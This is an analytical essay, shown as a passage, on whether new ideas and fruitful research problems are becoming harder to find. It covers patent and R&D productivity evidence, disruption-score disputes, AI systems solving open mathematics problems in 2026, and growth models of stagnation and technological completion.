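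Fort and colleagues partly address this by counting breakthrough patents, which are patents whose wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. The method correctly picks out the telephone, the typewriter and frozen food. But if thousands of companies file patents in a fashionable field, the field's early patents will resemble many later ones, whether or not the field produces much of value.

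Stock prices offer another test, because investors bid up a company's shares when it wins a valuable patent. Asterisk reports that the average patent has become less valuable by this measure, and takes the decline as further evidence that markets reward good inventions less than they used to. A simpler explanation is that the average patent now contains a smaller idea, and the stock price data don't show which explanation is right.

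The steady relationship between patents and growth is also consistent with each new idea mattering less, because it relates the percentage rise in patents to percentage growth. If a 10 percent rise in patents always brings the same growth, a firm needs 10 new patents to achieve it when it has 100, but 100 new patents when it has 1,000. Each new patent then contributes a tenth as much to percentage growth. Fort and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that researchers still produce as many patentable ideas as before, but weaker evidence that each idea contributes as much to growth.

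Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) point out in *The Rising Returns to R&D* that companies increased their research budgets, though managers should have noticed and made cuts if research productivity had really fallen by 8 to 10 percent a year. Using census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, they estimate that the return on an extra dollar of research has doubled since the 1970s.

They attribute the rise to competition. A company will pay for research only if the return covers the interest on the money and the value lost when rivals bring out something better. If interest is 5 percent and rivals destroy 10 percent of the value each year, research has to return 15 percent, or 30 percent if rivals destroy 25 percent. One of their examples is the spreadsheet program VisiCalc, which led the market from 1979 until Lotus replaced it a few years later.

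Research can earn companies more than it adds to the economy, because some of one company's gains may be a competitor's losses, as with Lotus and VisiCalc. Rising returns to companies are therefore compatible with the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found for the country as a whole.

### The burden of knowledge

Research costs can also rise without any depletion of discoveries, because people have to learn what is already known before they can add to it. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge in a 2009 article. According to Bloom and colleagues' summary, he found that the age at which inventors received their first patent had risen and that research teams had grown.

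Longer training leaves less time for research. Someone who reaches the frontier of a field at 25 and retires at 65 has 40 years to make discoveries. Someone who reaches it at 35 has 30 years, so society gets a quarter less research from each career.

Researchers can limit the burden by specialising, but then they have to work in teams. Suppose a project that one person could once do alone now takes four specialists, each working on it for as long as that person did. Research productivity then falls to a quarter of its old level, even though the problem itself is no harder.

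The burden of knowledge fits the view that discoveries create new ones at least as well as the view that they use up a fixed stock. If each discovery opens several new problems and researchers solve them, the amount to learn grows faster than it would if discoveries were running out. Research costs could therefore be rising because researchers have more to learn first, and neither Bloom and colleagues' figures nor a negative φ can distinguish this from costs rising because little is left to find.

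Better theories reduce how much researchers have to learn. A student today can learn from one textbook what took mathematicians in the seventeenth century decades to work out, and astronomers no longer have to master Ptolemy's epicycles. New fields reduce it even more because they have little literature to read. Ralph Merkle, for example, was still a student when he worked out how strangers could agree on a secret key. If the burden of knowledge were the main reason for rising research costs, we would expect discoveries to be cheap again in each new field, and the overall trend to depend on how often new fields appear.

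### What scientists think of past discoveries

Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to choose between pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries. The results give some idea of whether older fields still produce important discoveries. For each decade, Collison and Nielsen calculated the chance that a scientist would prefer a discovery from that decade to one from another decade. Physicists gave the highest ratings to the 1910s through the 1930s, when quantum mechanics was developed, and lower ratings to most later work. Chemists and medical scientists preferred the second half of the twentieth century to the first, but their ratings show no obvious trend within the second half.

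Even level ratings for Nobel-winning discoveries suggest rising costs, since the number of scientists grew enormously after 1950. The Nobel committees had many more discoveries to choose from, so the winners should have become more impressive. The size of the expected improvement depends on how common exceptional discoveries are. If the importance of discoveries has a thin tail, like adult height, even ten times as many candidates would improve the best one only a little, and a small decline in the typical discovery would cancel the gain.

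Older discoveries also have an advantage in such a survey. Scientists learned about them from textbooks, and researchers have had more time to find uses for them. A physicist in 1930 might not have ranked quantum mechanics as highly as physicists do now.

The survey provides little evidence about new fields, however, because it covers only Nobel-winning discoveries, and Alfred Nobel's will of 1895 provided science prizes only for physics, chemistry, and physiology or medicine. It could not include Turing's universal machine or public-key cryptography, since neither won a Nobel Prize. If major discoveries have shifted from physics to computer science, the ratings will show the decline in physics but not the rise of computer science.

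The information scientist Staša Milojević tracked the range of topics across science using phrases from the titles of papers. In random samples of 10,000 phrases, the number of different phrases generally rose through the twentieth century, but the rise slowed after the 1970s, and the number has recently fallen slightly. Because the samples are the same size every year, the total number of topics may still be growing as scientists publish more. But scientists seem to be adding papers on existing topics at least as fast as they open new ones. This is some of the most direct evidence against rapid replenishment, although titles are a rough guide to what scientists study, and a phrase such as "machine learning" can cover many new problems.

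### The dispute about disruptive papers

A disruptive discovery makes earlier work less relevant, so later researchers cite it without citing what came before. The sociologist Russell Funk's team used this idea to score how disruptive 45 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010 were, according to Physics World's *Progress could be slowing down in science and technology, finds study*.

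A paper's score depends on all the later papers that cite it or any of its sources. Each later paper counts as +1 if it cites the paper but none of its sources, −1 if it cites the paper and at least one of its sources, and 0 if it cites only the sources. The score is the average of these values. For example, if six of ten later papers cite only the paper, two cite both the paper and its sources, and two cite only the sources, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4.

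Average scores fell in every broad field, including from 0.36 in 1945 to about 0 in the physical sciences. Funk's team doubted that a shortage of easy discoveries could explain such a steep fall, since scientists still understand so little about phenomena such as consciousness. They thought a more likely explanation was that researchers have too much to learn and face too much pressure to publish. They also found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents per year stayed about the same while the total grew.

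In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues argued that gaps in the data caused the decline. If a database lists no sources for a paper, it cannot show later papers citing those sources, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Missing sources were more common for older papers. Suppose 20 percent of one year's papers have no recorded sources and score 1, while the rest average 0.05. The average for the year is then 0.24. If only 1 percent of a later year's papers lack sources, the average falls to about 0.06, even though the other papers are as disruptive as before.

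Holst and colleagues found that most of the original documents did list sources, so the entries were errors. When they kept these entries in the data, scores declined even after they shuffled the citations at random. Jeffrey Macher and colleagues found a related problem in the patent records, which left out citations to patents from before 1976. This made the earliest patents in the study look as if they drew little on previous work. Correcting this made the decline much smaller.

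Funk's team replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains when they exclude papers and patents without recorded sources. That may be right, but the remaining decline is smaller and harder to interpret. Papers now cite more sources, so a later paper is more likely to cite at least one of those sources too, which lowers the score even if discoveries are as original as ever. The disruption scores are therefore weak evidence for either picture, much weaker than the research costs for chips and drugs, which don't depend on how scientists cite one another.

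### Are new fields getting harder to find?

Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, thinks that individual technologies run into diminishing returns and that new ones take over. When a reader asked him whether new fields are also getting harder to find, he called this "the trillion-dollar question" and said he had no answer yet.

Suppose that a discovery in a new field takes one unit of research, and that this amount doubles every decade as the field ages. If a new field opens every decade and researchers move into it, no discovery takes them more than two units. But opening a field also takes research. If each field takes twice as much research to open as the one before, the total research needed for progress rises without limit, even though a new field opens every decade and is as rich as the first. To keep that total down, new fields must keep opening, and they must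 also either stay easy to open or become more valuable as they become harder to open.

Counting fields would not answer Crawford's question, because one field can be worth more than a hundred others. People also disagree about when a field begins. Computer science could date from Turing's paper in 1936, from the first electronic computers in the 1940s, or from 1962, when Purdue University opened the first computer science department in the United States.

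New fields might also have become scarcer because fewer people look for them. Bloom and colleagues mention that public funding of research has fallen as a share of the US economy, and suggest that a shortage of basic research may have made other research less productive. Companies may have moved researchers to protecting products they already sell. Either change would make new fields appear less often, even if they were no harder to find.

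The economy-wide figures are the best evidence available, because they include any growth that came from new fields. Antibiotics, semiconductors, software and genetic engineering all came into use during the decades in which research productivity fell 41-fold. Information technology reversed the fall for a while. In the 1990s, total factor productivity growth rose by more than research did, so research productivity was slightly higher than in the 1980s. By the 2000s, it had dropped to about 60 percent of its 1980s level.

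## Open problems in mathematics since AI began solving them

New fields take decades to develop, so it takes a long time to tell from economic data whether people are still finding them. Mathematics in 2026 provides a faster test. AI systems are solving famous problems so quickly that mathematicians should soon run short of good ones, unless the solutions lead to new problems at a similar rate.

### A year of solutions

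djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined, so the rate was more than 68 times the earlier average. The best single year before 2026 had four. In November Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, used its Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was arguably the most famous open problem of all.

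On 6 October, the AI company OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000.

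AI systems have also solved many of the problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a list of them online, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that the list had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones in August. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen himself, has stopped trying because, he said, "once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore."

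We would expect a powerful new tool to produce a burst of solutions whether the stock of problems is fixed or growing. Chemists had a similar burst of discoveries in the 1890s, when new techniques let them find the noble gases. The finite-pool and generative pictures differ on whether good new problems will then replace the ones AI has solved.

### Tao's argument that good problems are scarce

In September, Fields Medalist Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that people are now using up good open problems without replacing them, so such problems may become scarce (Tao, 2026).

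Fruitful problems can run short even though anyone can invent as many open problems as they like, because only a small part of the total is fruitful. Tao gives the example of asking for the digit of π in position 10^(10^10). Knowing that digit would probably give nobody an insight or a connection to another question. Many other problems are so easy or so hard that mathematicians would learn nothing by trying them.

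Earlier methods also made problems easy, but they had limits, and mathematicians could look for promising problems just beyond those limits. Calculus, for instance, made it routine to find the areas of many shapes but gave no simple formula for the length of an ellipse, and work on such lengths led to the theory of elliptic functions.

Tao thinks AI has no clear frontier of this kind. Some problems are still too hard for it, but nobody can say where they begin, partly because the technology changes quickly and partly because AI companies don't disclose their failures. Mathematicians therefore find it harder to identify promising problems. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can attract enough AI effort to solve it before their project has time to develop.

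One of OpenAI's October results shows how quickly the limits of mathematical knowledge can change. The positions of certain zeros of the zeta function determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of these zeros have a real part of 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, whereas earlier mathematicians had ruled out only a narrowing region near 1. The number of primes below x therefore differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8), which is about 10²¹ for x = 10²⁴.

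Number theorists could once have spent whole careers lowering the bound on the real parts of zeros from 7/8 towards 1/2. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 45 days after OpenAI's release, lowered it to 1/2 for the zeta function. This reduces the error in estimating the number of primes up to 10²⁴ to about 10¹².

### How frontiers can expand while good problems run short

A month after warning of scarcity, Tao (2026) wrote in his lecture slides *Math 2.0* that the frontiers of mathematics "will always continue to expand," because the number of possible problems is infinite and their difficulty has no upper limit. He added that most problems at the current frontier remain unsolved even after massive spending on computation. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this, since in October it fully solved only about 6 percent of the problems it tried.

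The two statements are compatible because the slides concern all unsolved problems, which never run out, while the September argument concerns only the minority that people can recognise as fruitful.

However, neither an infinite number of theorems nor unlimited difficulty guarantees a supply of worthwhile problems. Later digits of π, for example, are harder to compute than earlier ones but no more interesting.

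The comparison with water also suggests a more hopeful possibility, because countries can turn seawater into drinking water if they are willing to pay for it. Similarly, if mathematicians can work out which unsolved problems deserve attention, the shortage comes from the difficulty of finding good ones, and better search methods could make that easier.

### Whether new problems can keep pace

Tao's comparison with mining may be too pessimistic, because good problems could be replaced, though slowly. Suppose mathematicians know of 1,000 good problems, solve 50 a year and recognise 50 new ones. AI then raises the number they solve to 500 a year. If each solution immediately suggests one new problem, the stock will stay at 1,000. If new problems instead come from years of study and still appear at 50 a year, the stock will run out in a little over two years. From then on, mathematicians can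 solve only 50 good problems a year, however capable AI becomes.

In the example, solved problems still lead to as many new ones as before, but AI solves problems faster than the new ones appear, much as overfishing depletes a stock that can still replenish itself.

The renewal probably depends on slow human work. Tao and 24 other Fields medallists described that work in a September declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). When someone solves a famous problem, other mathematicians traditionally spend years discussing and simplifying the ideas until students can learn them from a textbook. The medallists consider solving problems a proxy for understanding, and warn that mass-producing answers "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas."

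Early in his career, the mathematician William Thurston quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* recounts that he was much less successful at explaining the ideas behind his proofs. Other mathematicians left the field, and it collapsed. Thurston concluded that people want to understand the answers for themselves as well as know them.

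Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, imagines many research groups, each spending a term or a year trying to understand a set of ideas from an AI system. By comparison, an average result in OpenAI's release took three hours of computing. Sahai therefore wants society to train more mathematicians. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for explanations that show why an idea is natural, as universities have long done for proofs. Either change could make new problems appear faster.

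In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) is more positive about the release itself. The Association for Human Mathematics objected that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson compares this objection to G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested his identities. He knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many new things with them. This supports the generative picture only if people or AI systems come to understand those ideas.

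### Secrecy about failures and ideas

Some of the scarcity comes from the way companies release results. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 problems. Henry Wilton complained in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that OpenAI had not shared how it selects problems or how often its attempts fail. A list of the roughly 3,600 problems missing from the October release would help mathematicians find the frontier that Tao cannot see, much as a Dead Drug Officer's reports would help drug researchers.

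Some groups do publish failures. Google DeepMind disclosed that one of its AI agents had solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems. The website Left to Solve, which offers open problems to anyone's AI agents, has a "graveyard" where it explains why it returned each unsuccessful attempt. But a record of failures soon goes out of date, because a newer model may easily solve a problem that an earlier one could not.

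Some mathematicians are also becoming more secretive. In *Open problems, open mathematics*, Auffinger (2026) reports that some colleagues plan to stop posting papers on the public server where mathematicians usually share them early. Others have rushed out papers for fear that someone else will carry out a strategy they have described. Auffinger now advises students to be careful about sharing unfinished work. Such caution makes good problems harder for others to find, even if just as many exist.

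Biologists faced a similar conflict during the Human Genome Project and adopted rules calling for the rapid public release of DNA sequences. A later agreement tried to ensure that those who produced the data received credit. Mathematicians could adopt similar rules, which would help reduce secrecy but would not relieve any shortage of open problems.

### Can AI pose fruitful problems?

If AI systems could identify good problems as well as they solve them, human ability to find problems would no longer limit progress. Many mathematicians doubt this will happen soon. A report by Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, which Tao (2026) quotes in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, lists identifying promising questions among the tasks for which human expertise will remain essential.

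Avigad (2026) writes in *The Future of Mathematics* that companies train AI with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many approaches and learns from those that succeed. This works well for proofs, because a computer can check them. It is harder to use for posing questions, because nobody can tell immediately whether a question is fruitful.

Avigad's example is a lecture by Bernhard Riemann. In 1853 Riemann offered his adviser, Carl Friedrich Gauss, three possible topics, and Gauss reportedly chose the one for which Riemann was least prepared. The lecture introduced the general idea of a manifold, a kind of space that can be curved. Albert Einstein used this geometry in general relativity about sixty years later, too late for any training process to have rewarded Riemann's choices.

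The example shows that this kind of training cannot directly teach a system which questions will matter in sixty years. But Riemann didn't receive that feedback either. He must have relied on judgement formed from the mathematics of his time, and AI systems learn from far more mathematics than he read. They might also learn from earlier signs of a good question, such as whether answering it helps to answer others.

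Two winners of the 2026 Fields Medal disagree about whether building new theories will remain the work of human mathematicians. At a July press conference reported by Understanding AI, Yu Deng predicted that mathematicians will supply new theories and frameworks while AI handles technical details, and that mathematicians will change what counts as a technical detail as AI improves. Jacob Tsimerman, who is joining OpenAI, doubts that building theories will stay beyond AI. He told Understanding AI that people had also said AI would never do mathematics, and then that it would never do research. Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI thinks the evidence so far doesn't settle whether AI will produce fundamentally new ideas.

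Mathematicians can also get problems from outside mathematics. Auffinger says biologists have many questions that need new mathematics, such as how to make sense of complex data that change over time. Attempts to understand how gene frequencies drift in a population have already helped motivate the study of new kinds of random processes. New instruments in biology could therefore supply mathematicians with problems even if pure mathematics stopped generating its own.

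### What the solutions have led to

In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have at most five such pairs, when they form a diamond made of two equilateral triangles. Erdős thought the largest possible number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements with more pairs than he thought possible, using ideas from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics.

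Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. Four of them, including Bloom, then applied related techniques to the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, which concerns how many different sums and products can be made from pairs of numbers in a set. If a number can be paired with itself, the set 1, 2, 3, 4 gives 7 sums and 9 products, while 1, 2, 4, 8 gives 10 sums and 7 products. The conjecture was that as sets grow, the larger of the two counts must grow almost as fast as the square of the set's size. The four found sets of real numbers for which both counts grow more slowly. The conjecture for whole numbers remains open.

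Results in the October release also build on one another. Leech and colleagues note that four other papers in the release cite the zeta function result, and that this result has led to at least one later paper. Another proof concerns whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. That proof depends on two more new results from the release.

These cases show that solved problems make others easier to solve, as the generative picture implies. But the sum-product conjecture was already decades old, and a solution that helps solve other old problems uses up the known stock faster. Solutions replenish the stock only when they raise questions that people would not otherwise have asked or thought worth asking. The unit distance result did this to some extent. Mathematicians had generally believed Erdős's estimate and wanted to prove it, and now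 they need a new one.

The branching number probably varies greatly between problems. Sutherland, a mathematician, told Scientific American that most Erdős problems stand alone and that solving them has few broader implications. Mathematicians rarely cite the solutions to the obscure ones. Such problems could be solved quickly without raising many new ones, but we may learn little from them about deeper problems such as the Riemann hypothesis.

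It is also too early to tell whether the 2026 solutions will open new fields. Complexity theory appeared nearly thirty years after Turing's paper, and almost none of the paper's influence was visible six months after it was published.

### Can anyone "solve" mathematics like chess?

In September, Buckmaster (2026) compared the arrival of AI in mathematics to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The next day, OpenAI announced its model's proof that the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down, which answered the Navier–Stokes problem. Buckmaster returned to the subject of AI in mathematics in *Mathematics is a subject for the young*.

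Strictly speaking, solving a game means knowing the result of perfect play. Nobody has done this for chess, but it is possible in principle because chess has finitely many positions. Mathematics has no such finite set to work through. People who say that AI has solved chess usually mean only that computers beat the best players, and AI could "solve" mathematics in this weaker sense while leaving endless problems open.

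In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) reject even this weaker comparison. They argue that an answer becomes a real solution only when people can understand the proof and use it to make further progress. OpenAI's proof for Navier–Stokes came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This makes the answer certain, but a reader may not understand why it is true. They add that mathematicians also develop concepts, connect areas and ask new questions, so mathematics would not be finished even if AI could explain all its solutions.

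This is a good argument that mathematicians will still have work. It is less clear that they will still have discoveries to make, because explaining a theorem that AI has already proved is different from finding a new one. djbinder points out that players of Go, another game in which computers beat the best humans, can go on competing with each other as before. Mathematics is easier to use up than chess in this respect, because it is cumulative. Two people can play the same chess opening repeatedly, but only the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis settles the question.

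Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto imagines a library that contains a proof of every theorem, with guides who can find and explain any of them. Litt expects mathematicians would be thrilled and immediately start asking questions. They would still be curious after the unsolved problems ran out, but they would be learning answers the library already held rather than discovering new ones.

### What the counts leave out

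The share of problems that AI has solved depends on who chose the problems and how much effort went into solving them. DeepMind's agent solved fewer than 3 percent of the Erdős problems it attempted. OpenAI reported results on about 9 percent of its 4,000 problems, and had earlier announced a rate of 45 percent. ProofAtlas's *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses AI models to rank problems by importance, while djbinder counts how often papers mention them. OpenAI's October release covered 90 of ProofAtlas's 500 problems.

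It isn't always clear whether a problem counts as solved. ProofAtlas lists 243 of its 500 problems as open but with some special cases solved. Solutions also differ in importance, as Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* observes, so a hundred minor results may matter less than one major one. Counterexamples can settle a question without explaining much, but AI does not seem to rely on them more than humans do. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, they make up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

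The most serious omission from djbinder's count is new problems. If someone lists 100 open problems and waits, the number still open can only fall. The count can therefore show how quickly mathematicians are using up famous problems, but not whether new ones are replacing them. A problem posed last month has not had time to appear in many papers, however fruitful it proves.

A longer list of open problems isn't evidence that the supply is being replenished either. Left to Solve has 57,410 open problems, but Tao argues that few problems are fruitful, and the total doesn't measure how many of these are. Bloom's list grew from nearly 1,000 problems to more than 1,200 in a year, but only because people were still finding old questions in Erdős's papers and letters.

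## What each picture implies for long-run stagnation

In the example of the 1,000 good problems, mathematicians who have used up the stock can still solve the 50 new ones that appear each year. Discoveries continue, but each year's 50 adds a smaller percentage to what people already know. People use "stagnation" to mean both this slowing growth and a complete halt.

With fading growth, the growth rate falls towards zero, but the level of technology rises without limit. If technology starts at 100 and gains 1 every year, growth falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent within a century, but technology eventually passes any given number. On a plateau, the level of technology approaches a ceiling. If it starts at 100 and gains 1 in the first year, ½ in the second, ¼ in the third and so on, it never passes 102.

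### Three futures from one equation

The idea equation, dA/dt = θ · S^λ · A^φ, can produce steady growth, fading growth or a plateau, depending on what happens to the number of researchers. Dividing it by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g = θ · S^λ / A^(1−φ)

More researchers raise the growth rate. If φ is below 1, more advanced technology lowers it.

Suppose the number of researchers grows at a rate of n a year. The top of the fraction then grows at λn and the bottom at (1−φ)g. If technology grows faster than λn/(1−φ), the bottom outpaces the top and growth slows. If technology grows more slowly than that, growth speeds up. It therefore settles at

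g = λn/(1−φ)

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because steady progress depends on a steadily growing number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues estimate that φ is close to −2 for the US economy when λ is 1. With those values, increasing the number of researchers by 3 percent a year produces 1 percent annual growth, and increasing it by 1 percent a year produces a third of a percent.

If the number of researchers stays constant, growth slows toward zero but technology has no ceiling, because A^(1−φ) rises by the same amount every year. With φ at −2, this quantity is the cube of the level of technology. If growth starts at 1 percent, the cube gains 3 percent of its starting value each year. Technology doubles after 233 years, when the cube has grown eightfold. The next doubling takes 1,867 years and the one after that nearly 15,000. When t is large, the growth rate after t years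 is about 1/((1−φ)t), or 0.03 percent after a thousand years.

If the number of researchers shrinks by a constant percentage each year, technology reaches a plateau. The table shows technology as a multiple of today's level, with φ at −2, λ at 1 and growth starting at 1 percent.

| Years from now | Researchers grow 3 percent a year | Researchers stay constant | Researchers shrink 1 percent a year |
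|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.59 | 1.43 |
| 500 | 148 | 2.52 | 1.58 |
| 1,000 | 22,000 | 3.14 | 1.59 |

All three columns assume the same degree of fishing out, so we can't tell from rising research costs alone whether growth will continue, fade or stop. We also can't conclude from those costs that the pool is finite, since technology has no upper limit in the first two columns.

Growth can also fade when past discoveries make new ones easier. With φ at 0.5 and a constant number of researchers, technology reaches 36 times today's level after a thousand years, but its growth rate falls from 1 percent to 0.17 percent a year. A constant number of researchers can keep growth from slowing only if φ is at least 1.

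### A shrinking population

A workforce that shrinks by 1 percent a year will do only as much research in its entire future as today's workforce would do in 100 years. The plateau in the last column, 1.59, therefore equals the level that a constant workforce reaches after a century.

In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Charles Jones (2022) thinks this case deserves attention because birth rates have fallen so low. He cites United Nations figures of 1.8 births per woman in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. A population needs slightly more than two to remain stable. Forecasters usually expect the world's population to level off at eight or ten billion, but it will shrink instead if birth rates everywhere fall to the levels of rich countries.

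In Jones's model everyone works and has ideas at the same time, so fewer people means fewer ideas. If g₀ is today's growth rate and the population shrinks at a rate of η (eta) a year, technology approaches

A* = A₀ · (1 + (1−φ)g₀/(λη))^(1/(1−φ))

Jones assumes that incomes initially grow 1 percent a year while the population shrinks 1 percent a year. Incomes eventually level off 60 to 90 percent above today's, depending on which of Bloom and colleagues' estimates he uses. In Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, φ is 1, so ideas don't get harder to find in the sense that matters for exponential growth, but incomes still level off, at about 2.7 times today's. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, in which knowledge and living standards stop growing while the population gradually disappears.

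A plateau is therefore possible even if the possibility space is infinite and ideas are as easy to find as Romer assumed. Avoiding it in this example would require a φ of at least 2, so that each discovery helped later ones enough to make up for the missing researchers. The estimate of −2 is far below that.

In this model, a constant population, however small, keeps producing new ideas, and incomes rise without limit. Jones also finds that when families choose how many children to have, population and incomes can both grow forever if society adopts the best policies soon enough. If it waits too long, even those policies lead to the Empty Planet.

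The number of researchers doesn't have to fall as soon as the population does, because a larger share of people can do research. Suppose 1 percent of workers are researchers and the population shrinks by 1 percent a year. Gradually raising that share to 10 percent would keep the number of researchers constant for about 230 years. Jones has also written about "finding new Einsteins", the talented people in China and India, and the women everywhere, who never had the chance to do research. Giving such people that chance would also postpone a plateau, but neither change can continue forever.

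Much past growth seems to have come from temporary changes of this kind. According to For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, Jones calculates that they account for about 1.7 percentage points of America's 2 percent annual growth since the 1950s. The remaining 0.3 points are close to what the formula gives when the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year.

The model also assumes that people never forget anything, but Jones mentions Michael Kremer's observation that Tasmania's technology declined over thousands of years. Suppose a constant number of researchers adds 1 percent to technology in the first year, φ is −2, and people lose 0.1 percent of what they know every year. Even this slow forgetting stops technology from rising past 2.15 times its starting level, because at that level new discoveries only replace what people forget. Forgetting was probably a greater danger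 on an isolated island than in a world with libraries, but it can also cause a plateau even if discoveries never run out.

### Crawford's argument about harder ideas

Gordon and others have argued that growth has slowed because ideas have become harder to find. In his 2022 essay *Draft for comment*, Jason Crawford agrees that ideas get harder to find but argues that this does not imply stagnation. He argues that people also get better at finding ideas, because there are more researchers with more money and better tools, so the growth rate depends on which change is faster.

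Crawford compares research productivity to an odd way of judging a sales team. Suppose a company grows from 5 salespeople to 10 in one year and to 20 the next, and each person always sells $1 million a year. Sales double both times, so growth is 100 percent in each year. But dividing the growth rate by the number of salespeople gives half the "productivity" in the second year, although nobody is selling less. For the same reason, research productivity can fall while growth stays steady. Crawford quotes Samuel Kortum, who wrote in 1997 that "rising research effort" may offset diminishing opportunities.

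Crawford's best evidence is that growth sped up over thousands of years. If harder ideas were all that mattered, progress would have been fastest among hunter-gatherers, who had all the easiest discoveries still to make. Romer showed with simple arithmetic that growth must have been slower in the past. If income per person was $40,000 in 2000 and had grown by 2 percent a year for the previous thousand years, people in the year 1000 would have lived on a hundredth of a cent a year. Crawford concludes that any explanation of the recent slowdown must identify something that changed in the middle of the twentieth century, and he suspects the change was in institutions.

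Crawford is right that ideas getting harder to find doesn't imply stagnation, which also follows from the derivations above. He is less convincing when he projects the long-run pattern into the future. In *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* (2023), he calls the slowdown a historical aberration and sees no reason why people's ability to find ideas should stop growing faster than the difficulty of finding them.

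The earlier acceleration may have depended on population. For most of history, better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas. If a 1 percent improvement in technology (A) supports m percent more researchers, the growth rate is proportional to A raised to the power mλ − (1−φ), so growth accelerates if mλ is greater than 1−φ. With λ at 1 and φ at −2, growth accelerates only if m is above 3.

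This feedback has broken down, because people in richer countries now have fewer children. Crawford himself notes that models with accelerating growth fit the record fairly well until about the 1960s and then diverge from it. The thousands of years of acceleration are therefore weak evidence about a future in which better technology no longer brings more people.

The supply of researchers could run short fairly soon. With φ at −2, keeping growth steady takes eight times as many researchers each time technology doubles. If the world has 10 million researchers today, it would need more than 5 billion after three doublings and 41 billion after four, about five times the present population. Crawford acknowledges that population size will eventually limit the number of researchers. Better tools could reduce the number needed, but φ already includes the help researchers have had from tools in the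 past.

### What a ceiling would do

In the finite-pool picture, growth ends even if the supply of researchers does not. The idea equation can include a maximum level of technology, M:

dA/dt = θ · S^λ · A^φ · (1 − A/M)

When technology is far below M, the last factor is close to 1 and has almost no effect. When technology reaches half of M, research is half as productive as it would be without a ceiling, and at 99 percent of M it is a hundredth as productive. Adding researchers brings technology close to M sooner but cannot push it past M.

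Steady exponential growth would reach even a very high ceiling fairly soon. At 2 percent a year, technology would reach ten times its present level in 116 years and a million times in about 700 years. A ceiling ten times higher would allow only another 116 years of growth.

If growth fades, the same ceiling hardly matters because technology would take so long to reach it. With a constant number of researchers, φ at −2 and growth starting at 1 percent a year, technology would take about 33,000 years to reach ten times today's level, and each further tenfold increase would take a thousand times as long as the last. People in that world would find research very slow, but they would be wrong to conclude that they had nearly run out of things to discover.

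Economists who want to know whether growth will end therefore need to forecast at least the number of researchers and the height of any ceiling. The number of researchers could produce a plateau within a couple of centuries, regardless of the ceiling.

### Bostrom's technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of what an end to technological progress would be like. His technological completion conjecture holds that, as long as scientific and technological work does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that any possible technology could provide.

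The conjecture assumes that research continues on a large enough scale. It would not in Jones's Empty Planet scenario, where all future research adds up to a century of today's effort. Bostrom pointed out two other ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop even with unlimited effort, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research in general continues.

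The words "important" and "basic" limit the conjecture to functions such as curing infections, so it doesn't imply that people will eventually build every possible design.

Bostrom defines technological maturity as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum that anyone could feasibly achieve. Maturity requires more than the conjecture does. If there are infinitely many important capabilities, people could obtain each of them at some time without ever having nearly all of them, just as someone who counts 1, 2, 3 and so on forever reaches every whole number eventually but never finishes. Maturity also requires that there is a maximum and that people can get close to it in the time and with the resources they have.

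The completion conjecture therefore fits either picture, while maturity fits the finite-pool picture much better. Physical limits on how well any design can perform a function, such as the limit on light per watt, make maturity plausible for many existing functions, but they don't show that there are few functions worth having.

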